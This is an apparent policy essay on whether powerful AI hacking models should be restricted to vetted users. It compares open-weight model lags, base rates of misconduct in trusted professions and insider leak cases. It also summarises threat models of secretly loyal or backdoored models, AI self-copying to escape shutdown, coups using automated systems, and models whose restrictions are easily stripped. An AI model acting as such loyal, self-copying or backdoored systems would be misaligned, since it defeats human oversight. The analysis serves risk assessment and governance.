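The latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking comes from the research group Epoch AI. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that combines many security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on it and the two leading closed models score 171, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The lag in general ability, which Raschka (2026) calculated for 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is shorter.

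| Estimate | Ability measured | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, US open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures don't show that the hacking gap widened between July and October. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its measurements the gap had narrowed. Epoch's October figure may already be out of date, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind a developer's best private model must be longer.

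AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't establish whether either model could get as far against a company that had them. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model.

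Fasano and colleagues say that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That claim goes slightly further than Epoch's index supports, since Mythos Preview scores 165 there, five points more than GLM-5.3. But an attacker may not need the extra capability. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that were already public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. In one, visiting a website was enough to let the attacker take files from the visitor's computer.

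This experiment complicates the case for trusted access. A published fix shows attackers where the old code was flawed, and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still running that code. When vetted defenders fix thousands of flaws in open-source software, they also publish thousands of these hints, and attackers can use a model that no company controls to interpret them.

Attackers have begun to take an interest in open-source AI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily GLM-5.2 drops its restrictions. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The title of Saxe's essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos,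 is the real security emergency*, sums up the critics' complaint about priorities.

The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's files in April. He expected more break-ins but not a new order of danger, and he noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of change. After a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people called Black October, he revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stands by his view there, but he admits to being nervous about it and says he is no security expert. Victims can take months to notice a break-in, so one quiet month is thin evidence for his view.

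### What a head start is worth

Supporters of trusted access mostly accept that open models will catch up, but reply that the purpose is to give defenders time to fix flaws before that happens. In the about five months between the start of Glasswing and the arrival of GLM-5.3, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, despite the repair backlog.

They also doubt that equal access would produce a balance. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains why equal access might favour attackers. A defender must check every system it owns, while an attacker needs only one way in. If the best results require running a model for a long time, the defender has to pay to run it on all its systems, and the attacker only on the few worth robbing. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. A criminal loses little when an AI agent crashes a victim's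 server, but a hospital can't let its own agent do that. A developer can also relax a restriction later but can't take back a model it has published.

Ee and Kraprayoon offer the best answer for defenders outside the trusted group. They argue that a water company usually lacks skilled staff more than it lacks permission to use a model. Even if it is given a powerful model or can download one, it may have nobody who can connect the model safely to its pumps. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that fit those defenders' systems, and send engineers to install them. UPGRADE, an American health research programme, already does something similar, spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment.

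That works better for the water company than for the researcher in Nairobi, who has the skill and lacks only the access. For people like her, the open-access critics seem to be right that restricting access leaves their clients less protected, even if it protects others.

The two camps disagree less about timing than they seem to. Even Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By doing so, the company accepted that some defenders should get access first. It disagrees with OpenAI and Anthropic about how long the others should wait, and two weeks is too short for most repairs to reach users.

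### Failures that nobody can undo

The opposite critique is about what happens when trust fails. The average number of failures is a reasonable guide to whether a scheme is worthwhile if the damage can be repaired, but if a single failure would do permanent damage, the chance of at least one matters much more.

Suppose a scheme has N members and each has the same independent chance p of turning harmful in a year. The chance of at least one failure is then

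1 − (1 − p)^N

In the earlier illustration, one approved organisation in a thousand turns harmful each year. With 50 members, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% in a year and 39% over ten years. With 2,000 members, it is about 86% in the first year. Careful vetting lowers the chance that any one member turns harmful, but continuing to add members cancels the gain. A developer might accept those odds for a tool whose misuse leads to an expensive break-in, but even 5% is far too high if the harm from misuse could not be reversed.

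The argument therefore depends on which harms are permanent. Most harm from hacking is not, because victims restore their files and software makers issue updates. But a patient whose records become public can't make them private again. The theft of a powerful model's files is a better candidate for permanent harm, because nobody can recall the copies.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports two opposing views on whether a model could escape human control by copying itself. A former Anthropic employee told CBS News that humans could not unplug a leading model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of that, since such models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers". Tait's point seems sound for ordinary computers, but a government that stole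 a model's files would have its own data centres.

### Companies and governments that nobody can overrule

Trusted-access schemes examine AI companies' customers, but nobody examines the companies themselves in the same way. The security professionals Johnson interviewed complained that the United States has neither federal oversight of these companies nor truly independent review. Senior employees can use models that no customer has seen, and it is unclear who would revoke their access if one of these employees turned harmful.

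Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought pursue this worry to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country, they observe, has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry them out, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt collapses. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group might take advantage:

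- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey the head of state. An illegal order then meets no resistance.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everybody. The army and the ministries adopt it, and it may pass the loyalty on to later models that it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have a far stronger model than anyone else, and use it to plan, persuade and break into systems before outsiders know what it can do.

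*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two ways in which police and soldiers restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and a government that mistreats them or the communities they come from risks being overthrown. Automation weakens both restraints. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually come to use it for their own ends. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), people could take control of automated armies through hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, or hacking. A model that can break into well-defended systems would help with the hacking.

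Nobody has yet seized a state in this way, and the argument assumes AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale. It is a forecast, so it should carry less weight than a record of events. The part about abuse by governments is less speculative, since some have bought hacking tools to fight crime and then used them against journalists and opponents.

### Pauses and bans

Vetting more customers won't help if the people at the top are the problem, so some critics want to slow or stop development of the capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay. Its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

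Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to a Reason article that November, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits it treats as precursors, and would pause the development of advanced AI.

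Many security specialists think the danger behind such proposals is exaggerated. Amodei warned in a September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", because it doesn't explain how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police. Matt Hartman, a former American cybersecurity official, says companies can limit what agents may do and watch for unusual activity, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. These objections count against one predicted catastrophe but don't address the argument about who controls the companies.

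Supporters of trusted access reply more directly that a pause binding only American companies would leave GLM-5.3 with everyone who has downloaded it, while defenders waited for something better. This argument is convincing for abilities that open models already have or will soon have, but weaker for abilities well beyond those, where a delay at the leading companies might delay everyone, particularly if rivals learn by copying.

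They can also point out that a developer that withholds a model from customers still has it, and so does anyone the developer favours. Exclusive access is one of the three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe, and their remedies include sharing capabilities among several independent parties and checking models for hidden loyalties. By that reasoning, giving 2,000 organisations a strong model may be safer than leaving one company with a secret one. To keep a capability from everyone, developers would have to refrain from building it, and governments would need some way to confirm that they had.

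The fear of concentrated power is a good argument against any scheme in which the company that grants access is accountable to nobody. Neither OpenAI's access tiers nor Anthropic's would stop the company's own executives from misusing the AI. But the same fear is not a simple argument for withholding access.

### Four disputed questions

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power any company should have, and evidence won't settle that part. The rest depends largely on four questions of fact.

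1. **How often do trusted defenders turn harmful?** If one organisation in a million did so each year, a scheme with 2,000 members would have about a 0.2% annual chance of a failure, and refusing the researcher in Nairobi would be hard to defend. At one in a hundred, failures would be routine, and the case for withholding the most dangerous tools would be much stronger.
2. **Can anyone foresee which ones will?** If vetting picks out the dangerous applicants, developers can safely admit small and unfamiliar ones. If it can't, a preference for large, well-known firms keeps people out without making anyone much safer.
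3. **Can anyone stop them in time?** Monitoring that catches misuse within minutes could make up for poor vetting. It would do nothing about a thief who already has the model's files, or about a developer that monitors only its customers.
4. **Would AI systems do better?** An AI defender has no debts to pay off and no family for a blackmailer to threaten. But thousands of copies of one model may share the same hidden fault, whereas thousands of people are unlikely to turn harmful on the same day.

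## How often vetted and licensed people cause harm

Nobody has counted how many ransom negotiators betray their clients, but researchers have counted offenders in several other groups of trusted people, in one case going back to 1947. These counts give a base rate for each group, which is the share of the whole group that causes harm in a stated period.

Among Americans, the recorded yearly rate of harm ranges from about one in 170 for financial advisers to less than one in a million for people with security clearances. People with clearances may well be more honest than financial advisers, but not by enough to explain a gap this large. Most of it seems to come from differences in what the researchers counted and how much harm went undiscovered.

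### What researchers have counted

American financial advisers have the most complete records. They must disclose customer complaints, regulatory penalties, criminal cases and personal bankruptcies to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under authority from Congress and makes the records public. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected these records for all of the roughly 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015.

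A disclosure doesn't always mean wrongdoing. FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, and Egan and colleagues treated only six as misconduct. These include complaints that ended in a payment to the customer, final penalties from a regulator, and departures from a firm after allegations. They left out complaints that were still pending and those the adviser won.

By this measure, 0.60% of advisers had new misconduct on their records each year. Some of them may have been blameless, since a firm can settle a weak complaint to avoid the cost of fighting it. But the median settlement was $40,000, a large sum for a weak complaint, and 27% of current advisers with any misconduct on record had two or more cases. Egan and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced about 2%.

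About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found work elsewhere in the industry within a year. That left only about 28 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct out of the business. The firms that hired them tended to already have more employees with misconduct records, and to dismiss fewer people for new offences. Anyone could look up these advisers' records, which suggests that the registry of ransom negotiators DigitalMint proposed would do little to keep offenders out unless employers and clients act on it.

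Arrests of police officers are harder to count, because no US government body collects nationwide figures on them. For *Police Integrity Lost*, Stinson, Liederbach and colleagues (2016) counted them from news reports instead. They ran automated Google searches on 48 terms every day, read the resulting articles, and checked them against other reports and court records where they could. They found 5,545 state and local officers who were arrested between 2005 and 2011.

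*Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2008* (Reaves, 2011) counted about 765,000 full-time officers with general powers of arrest, so the rate was 7.2 arrested officers per 1,000 over the seven years, or about one per 1,000 a year. (Stinson and colleagues print the rate as 0.72 per 1,000, apparently a slip for 0.72%.) The project's database, Bowling Green State University's *The Henry A. Wallace Police Crime Database*, now lists 16,758 officers for 2005 to 2021, an average of 986 a year, compared with 792 in the earlier period. The average may have risen because more officers are committing crimes, because more local news is online, or because the researchers found older cases they had missed.

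The arrests are for any crime, on or off duty. The most common serious charges were simple assault, in 13% of cases, and drunk driving, in 12.5%. An officer who drives drunk hasn't used his position to commit the crime. Crimes for profit are closer to what Martino did, and they made up 1,591 of the 6,724 arrest cases. Some officers account for several cases, so at most 0.03% of officers were arrested for these crimes each year. An arrest also doesn't prove guilt. Stinson and colleagues could trace the outcome of about 3,900 cases, and 72% of those ended in a conviction.

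The usual measure for doctors is discipline by the state boards that license them. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook for the campaign group Public Citizen, uses figures from a national data bank to which the boards must report. It counts only actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking or suspending a licence. It excludes probation because boards can't enforce most of its conditions.

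The country's 64 medical boards took an average of 1,245 serious disciplinary actions a year, or 0.81 for every 1,000 licences. The rate per doctor could be somewhat higher or lower, because a doctor licensed in three states counts three times in the total and may also count three times among the disciplined if all three boards act.

People with security clearances, whom the government has investigated and judged fit to see classified information, cause harm at the lowest rate. The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986 after learning that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had been spying for 20 years. Its studies of American spies covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) brought the total to 209 through 2015.

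Herbig worked mainly from press reports, books and other public sources. She included people convicted of espionage or a closely related crime, and people who were not convicted of these crimes despite clear evidence, for example because they defected, died or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. Of the 209 people she included, 67 began spying after 1989, and 37 of those held a clearance when they started, an average of about 1.4 a year over 26 years.

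The rate is a rough estimate because the government has published full counts of clearance holders only since about 2010. It counted more than four million then, and estimates for some earlier years are much lower. If the true number ranged between two and five million, the yearly rate was between one in 1.4 million and one in 3.5 million. Another six people in Herbig's recent group had already lost their access but still used information they remembered or had kept. Including them barely changes the rate.

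| Group | Size | What counts as harm | Period | Yearly rate | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 1.2 million over the whole period | Upheld or settled complaint, official penalty, or departure after allegations | 2005–2015 | 0.60% | Losses that clients don't notice or don't complain about |
| State and local police | 765,000 | Arrest for any crime | 2005–2011 | 0.10% | Crimes without an arrest, and arrests that no news outlet reported |
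| State and local police | 765,000 (2008 figure) | The same | 2005–2021 | 0.13% | The same |
| Doctors | About 1.5 million licences | Loss, suspension or restriction of a licence | 2021–2023 | 0.08% | Harm that nobody reports, or that a board doesn't punish |
| Security-clearance holders | Roughly 2 to 5 million | Espionage or a related crime | 1990–2015 | About 0.00005% | Spies whom nobody has caught, and cases that remain secret |

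The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who handle nuclear weapons, offers a rougher comparison. Commanders remove people from that duty for drinking, drug use, illness, negligence or a bad attitude. In the 1970s and 1980s they removed a few per cent of the workforce each year. That rate is much higher than any in the table, but it counts people whom commanders worried about, and hardly any of them had harmed anyone with a nuclear weapon or tried to. A high rate may be a good sign, because it reflects commanders' caution.

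Handgun-licence holders have passed a much lighter check. Texas publishes the number of its licence holders convicted of certain crimes each year, which has recently been on the order of one in 10,000 holders. Not all of those crimes involve a gun. Licence holders also resemble trusted defenders only loosely, because most are protecting themselves, not the public.

### One group can have several rates

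The rate for financial advisers in the table is about seven times the rate for doctors, but this doesn't mean that doctors are seven times as trustworthy. The table counts only serious discipline for doctors, meaning a board's decision to restrict a licence. Egan and colleagues also cite a yearly medical malpractice rate of roughly 1%, which is higher than the rate for advisers and 12 times the rate of serious discipline.

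Even malpractice records miss most of the harm. Oshel and Steinbrook describe a federal study that looked for injuries directly in the hospital records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. The researchers estimated that 134,000 Medicare patients were harmed by their care in October 2008, and that 59,000 of those cases were preventable. At that rate there would be about 700,000 preventable cases a year among these patients, compared with 1,245 serious disciplinary actions for the whole profession. Few of the injuries were deliberate, and a doctor who makes an honest mistake has not turned harmful in the sense used here. But some doctors who have turned harmful must be hidden among those who made honest mistakes.

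The contrast is even larger among clearance holders. The summary of a 2024 study in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* describes 42,962 people in the Defense Department's system for judging security incidents, using data from fiscal year 2022. That is about 30,000 times the number of cleared people who began spying in an average year. An incident raises doubt about whether someone should keep a clearance, but usually no secret has reached a foreign government. The risk from insiders can therefore look alarming or negligible depending on which figure is chosen.

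These gaps arise because harm passes through several stages before it becomes a statistic. Someone must notice it, report it, and persuade an authority to act, and then a researcher must be able to find the record. Counts taken early in this process include many innocent people, and later ones miss many guilty people.

Financial misconduct comes to light fairly easily. Clients can see a loss on their statements, and a firm can pay them without anyone proving a crime. Espionage is harder to notice because the government still has its documents and may not know that anyone copied them. Even when investigators identify a spy, prosecutors may accept a plea to a lesser charge to keep secrets out of court. Herbig includes such cases if the evidence of spying is clear and public, but she expects others remain hidden.

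Spies can also go undetected for decades. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported to Cuba for 17 years. Marta Velazquez, who recruited her, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, and the public did not learn of it until 2013. The count of spies who began after 1989 is probably still growing, since someone who started in 2010 could still be active today. Even if only one in ten cleared spies has been discovered, the yearly rate would be no higher than one in 140,000, far below the figure for advisers. Poor detection explains part of the gap, and most of the rest is probably due to the difference between selling a client an unsuitable investment and betraying one's country.

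The authorities who keep the records also differ in how actively they pursue misconduct. Ohio's medical board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, almost 11 times the rate in neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think Ohio's doctors are worse and attribute the difference to the boards. Stinson and colleagues similarly warn against using their data to compare police departments, because a department that investigates its officers thoroughly may have more of them arrested than a corrupt one that protects them.

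An AI developer faces the same problem if it publishes the number of accounts it has closed for misuse. A high number could mean that misuse is common or that the developer is good at detecting it. To make the number interpretable, the developer would have to explain what it counted, at what stage, and how many users it had monitored for how long.

### Yearly rates and career rates

Egan and colleagues report that 0.60% of financial advisers have new misconduct in any one year, and that 7.28% have had some during their careers. The career figure makes headlines as "one in thirteen". Comparing it with the yearly rate for police makes advisers look 70 times worse, which is unfair because the two figures cover different lengths of time.

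If someone has the same chance p of causing harm each year, the chance that they cause harm at least once in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The average adviser had 11 years of experience. With p at 0.60%, the formula gives 6.4% over 11 years, close to the 7.28% that Egan and colleagues found. The match is only approximate because some advisers offend repeatedly and most never do. For a police officer with a 0.1% yearly chance of arrest, the risk over a 25-year career would be about 2.5%, or one officer in 40. For a clearance holder with a yearly chance of one in two million, the risk over 30 years would be about one in 67,000.

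Career figures are useful to a patient who wants to know how likely a doctor is to have ever been in trouble. A developer that runs a trusted-access scheme decides each year whom to keep, so the yearly rate is more useful to it. The developer can multiply that rate by the number of members to estimate how many cases to prepare for each year.

### From a rate to a number of failures

If each of N members independently has a chance p of turning harmful in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because (1 − p)^N is the chance that none do. The table shows this chance in a scheme with 5,000 members for a range of values of p.

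| Yearly rate per member | Measured rate of similar size | Average offenders a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Misconduct by financial advisers | 30 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | Arrests of police | 5 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | Convictions of Texas handgun licensees | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001% | None of the above | 0.05 | 5% | 39% |
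| 0.00005% | Espionage by clearance holders | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The chance of a failure in a given year changes fastest when the annual rate p is near 1/N, which is 0.02% for 5,000 members. Well above that rate, at least one failure a year is almost certain, and well below it, most years have none. The measured rates fall on both sides. Egan and colleagues cite a rate of less than 0.01% a year for corruption among public employees, while the police rate for crimes of profit could be as high as 0.03%. Although these are fairly similar kinds of betrayal, in a scheme with 5,000 members the first rate would make a failure in a given year less likely than not, and the second would make it about 78% likely.

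It also matters whether N counts organisations or people. Any of the thousands of people inside OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces could turn harmful. If an organisation has ten users, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning harmful in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in 1,000. With 500 users, it is about 5%. A large, respected company may therefore be a greater risk than a small one, even if its staff are just as honest, though it is also more likely to have a security department that watches them.

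The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that members are independent. The BlackCat attackers worked together, and Velazquez recruited Montes after they met as students. Family or friends recruited 40% of the people in Herbig's latest group who had been recruited by someone. When offenders come in groups, the average number of offenders stays the same but there are fewer separate events.

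For example, police-like rates would produce five offenders a year among 5,000 members. If offenders always acted in groups of three, there would be 1.67 groups a year on average, and the chance of any offending in a given year would fall from 99% to 81%. Years without offenders would be more common, so a single one would be even weaker evidence of safety, and each failure would involve three insiders who could cover for one another.

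### How much a clean record proves

A developer may respond that its scheme has run for some time without a known case. But by the rule of three, if nobody has offended in n member-years, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A member-year is one member with access for one year, so 5,000 members for one year and 1,000 members for five years both count as 5,000.

The rule comes from the same formula. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no offenders in n member-years is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a rate if this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

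With 5,000 clean member-years, the limit is therefore 0.06%, which makes a rate as high as that of police arrests very unlikely. But if the true rate were 0.06%, a scheme with 5,000 members would average three offenders a year, and the developer would have been lucky to see none so far. To bring the limit down to 0.001%, the developer would need 300,000 clean member-years, which would take 5,000 members 60 years. To show that its users are as reliable as clearance holders appear to be, it would need about six million.

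The current schemes are far short of these totals. Suppose OpenAI had found no harmful organisation among its 2,000 members between early September and early December 2026. That is about 500 organisation-years, so by the rule of three the yearly rate could still be as high as 0.6% per organisation. Even a perfect record would therefore not rule out organisations turning harmful as often as financial advisers incur misconduct findings. By the time the schemes reach these totals, AI companies may have replaced the models several times, and the rate for one model may not hold for a more capable one.

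All of this assumes that the developer would know about every case. Records can miss cases, as they seem to have in Pennsylvania. The state's board for doctors with an M.D. degree had almost 56,000 licensees, but it reported only 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Taken at face value, the 2023 figure would mean that fewer than one doctor in 18,000 deserved serious discipline. At Ohio's rate, the board would have taken about 100 actions a year. It is much more likely that the board failed to act, or to report its actions, than that doctors' conduct suddenly improved.

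A clean record is proportionally weaker evidence when monitoring catches only some offenders. If a developer would notice only one harmful member in five, 5,000 clean member-years are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%, five times the limit if it noticed them all. Recent months are even weaker evidence because harm often takes time to surface. For most of the two years before the FBI caught Martino, DigitalMint could have pointed to a clean record.

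A developer could learn more by testing its own monitoring. It could pay a few trusted members to imitate misuse, without warning the staff who watch the logs, and count how many attempts the staff catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, finding no real offenders is fairly good evidence that misuse is rare, but if they catch only five, it is very little evidence.

### Why the worst case matters as well as the rate

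To estimate the harm expected in a year, a developer needs to know the number of trusted people, the yearly rate at which they turn harmful, and the average harm one offender does. The expected harm is the product of the three, so a low rate can be worse than a high one if the group is larger or each offender does more harm.

Misconduct settlements cost the financial industry almost half a billion dollars a year, according to Egan and colleagues. That is about $700 for each of the roughly 700,000 advisers working in a typical year. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.001% of vetted AI users turned harmful each year, one six-hundredth of the rate for advisers, but that each case cost $1 billion. The expected loss would be $10,000 per user per year, about 14 times the figure for advisers, even though the AI users turned harmful far less often.

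The average harm is hard to estimate because a few very large cases can dominate it. The median settlement for an adviser's misconduct was $40,000, but the mean was about $550,000. Martino's five clients paid ransoms totaling more than a hundred times that mean.

Records of past harm can miss the largest cases. Suppose one offender in a thousand caused $100 billion in damage. That would add $100 million to the average harm per offender, yet a researcher who studied 209 offenders, as many as Herbig did, would have an 81% chance of finding no such case. The researcher's average could be accurate for the cases studied and still be far too low as a forecast. This is a particular problem for AI because the tools keep getting stronger, and an offender in 2027 may be able to do things that no offender in the records could have done.

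This is a reason to limit what a single member can do, as well as to choose members carefully. Halving the largest possible loss may reduce expected harm by nearly as much as halving the rate at which members cause harm, and it doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. Anthropic's block on launching ransomware in its Red Team tier works this way, and protects against both dishonest testers and the theft of an honest tester's account.

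### The closest match for vetted AI users

None of the groups is a close match for people with access to restricted AI models. Doctors resemble them least, because most of the harm doctors do comes from error. Arrests of police officers include too many crimes unrelated to the job to be a good comparison, though the smaller group of crimes for profit is relevant.

Financial advisers have more in common with the AI users. They work for private companies that choose their own staff, and they can make money from the people who trust them. Their rates of misconduct also vary widely between firms. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had misconduct on record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. If security firms vary as much, a developer's overall misconduct rate could be several times higher or lower depending on which organisations it chooses. But most adviser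 misconduct involves a dispute over money that the victim can recognise, whereas the victim of a skilled hacker may never learn who attacked them or with which tool.

On balance, clearance holders are the best comparison for the kind of harm that matters most. They have access to something dangerous that others can't get, they can misuse it in secret, and one person can do great damage for years. Very few ever misuse it, but their rate probably understates the risk from AI users. Before granting a clearance, government investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly check who applicants are, where they work and what they intend to do. A spy also usually needs a foreign government to deal with, whereas a hacker with a working exploit can extort money from victims directly, as the BlackCat attackers tried to do. Finally,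 the rate for clearance holders includes only the spies who were caught.

On the other hand, AI users who know that the developer records their requests may be less tempted to misuse the system. That could lower the rate of harm, but no one has measured by how much.

A plausible range for deliberate harm by vetted AI users is therefore from about 0.00005% a year, the rate for known spies, to about 0.03%, the highest rate consistent with arrests of police officers for crimes committed for profit. For 5,000 users, the yearly chance of at least one offender would be between 0.25% and 78%. A developer that needs a single planning figure could reasonably use one in 10,000, which is nearer the top of the range because AI users are checked less thoroughly than clearance holders. At that rate, a scheme with 20,000 individual users would have two offenders in an average year, and an 86% chance of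 at least one. The operator of a scheme that size should assume that a user will turn harmful within a year or two, and plan for what that person could do before anyone notices.

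## What vetted companies and governments did with hacking tools

Police officers and financial advisers are only loosely comparable to people who hold hacking tools. Exploit makers, intelligence agencies and spyware companies are a much closer match, because outsiders want what they have and a single stolen copy can do harm in many places. Hardly any of them publish counts of misuse, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. These cases are good evidence of how long people take to notice a failure and how much they can still undo by then, but they can't show how common misuse is.

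| Tool | Who did the vetting | What went wrong | Time until somebody noticed | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits made by Trenchant, a defence contractor | An intelligence agency, then the contractor | A manager sold eight of them to a Russian broker | 30 months | Software makers could repair the flaws, if anyone told them |
| Hacking tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | The US government | Unknown people obtained the tools and published them | Unknown | Microsoft repaired the main flaw, but many users didn't install the repair |
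| Cobalt Strike, software for simulated attacks | The seller | Criminals copied it | No clear starting date | Hosting companies could shut criminals' servers, but the copies remain |
| Brute Ratel, a rival product | The seller | Criminals posed as customers, and later copied it | Within two years of its launch | The seller could cancel a licence, but not a copy |
| Pegasus and Graphite, spyware for governments | The sellers and Israel's defence ministry | Journalists and activists became targets | Often months or years | The seller could disconnect a customer, but not recover private data |
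| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Outsiders used the model with a contractor's help | Two weeks, at least in public | Anthropic could close the route |

### The manager who oversaw the search for himself

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, looks for unknown flaws in widely used software and builds exploits for them, which it sells to the US government and a few close allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, had the kind of background vetting officers look for. He had served in the air force reserves and worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA. By 2016 he was working for a company that later became part of Trenchant.

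In April 2022 Williams, using the name John Taylor, contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs the sales from court documents. The first contract was for about $240,000. One from December 2023 promised $2 million, matching a price the broker had advertised publicly. The contracts also included further payments if the exploits kept working, and in one case Williams agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month.

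The former general manager of a U.S. defense contractor stole at least eight components over three years. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). His job paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software. Prosecutors said the company confirmed this by matching company-specific data in a component an unauthorised vendor was selling. That same month Williams became general manager, and Trenchant had him oversee the employee investigating the leak. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had broken a rule about connecting to the internet.

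In February 2025 Williams told a subordinate that he was suspended on suspicion of working for another company. Trenchant then fired the man, who learned from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, which he denies. At the sentencing, prosecutors said Williams "stood idly by" while this employee took the blame for him. Williams' lawyer replied that the company had fired the man for his own misconduct. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) adds that Apple warned the man in March 2025 that somebody had targeted his personal iPhone with spyware. Nobody has publicly established who targeted him.

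In June 2025 Williams signed a contract to sell another tool for $500,000, and he delivered the code days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft. During one interview he suggested to the agents how an insider might have taken the code. When they confronted him with evidence in August, he admitted that he had used that method.

The company therefore took 30 months to learn that it had a leak, and the FBI took about ten more to get a confession from the man responsible. The second delay is more troubling because everyone concerned knew by then that only a small number of people could have taken the tools, yet the company gave one of them a senior role in the investigation. Trenchant seems to have treated seniority as evidence of innocence. The case looks like drift, in the sense used earlier, since Williams had worked in this field for years before the first sale in the court record.

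The judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. In May 2026 the court also ordered him to pay $10 million to his former employer and its parent company, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, as Zero Day reported. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on Williams' own estimate of the value of two of the eight tools. These sums all measure the companies' lost business. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm to people whose devices were attacked with the exploits, if any were.

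### Where the exploits went

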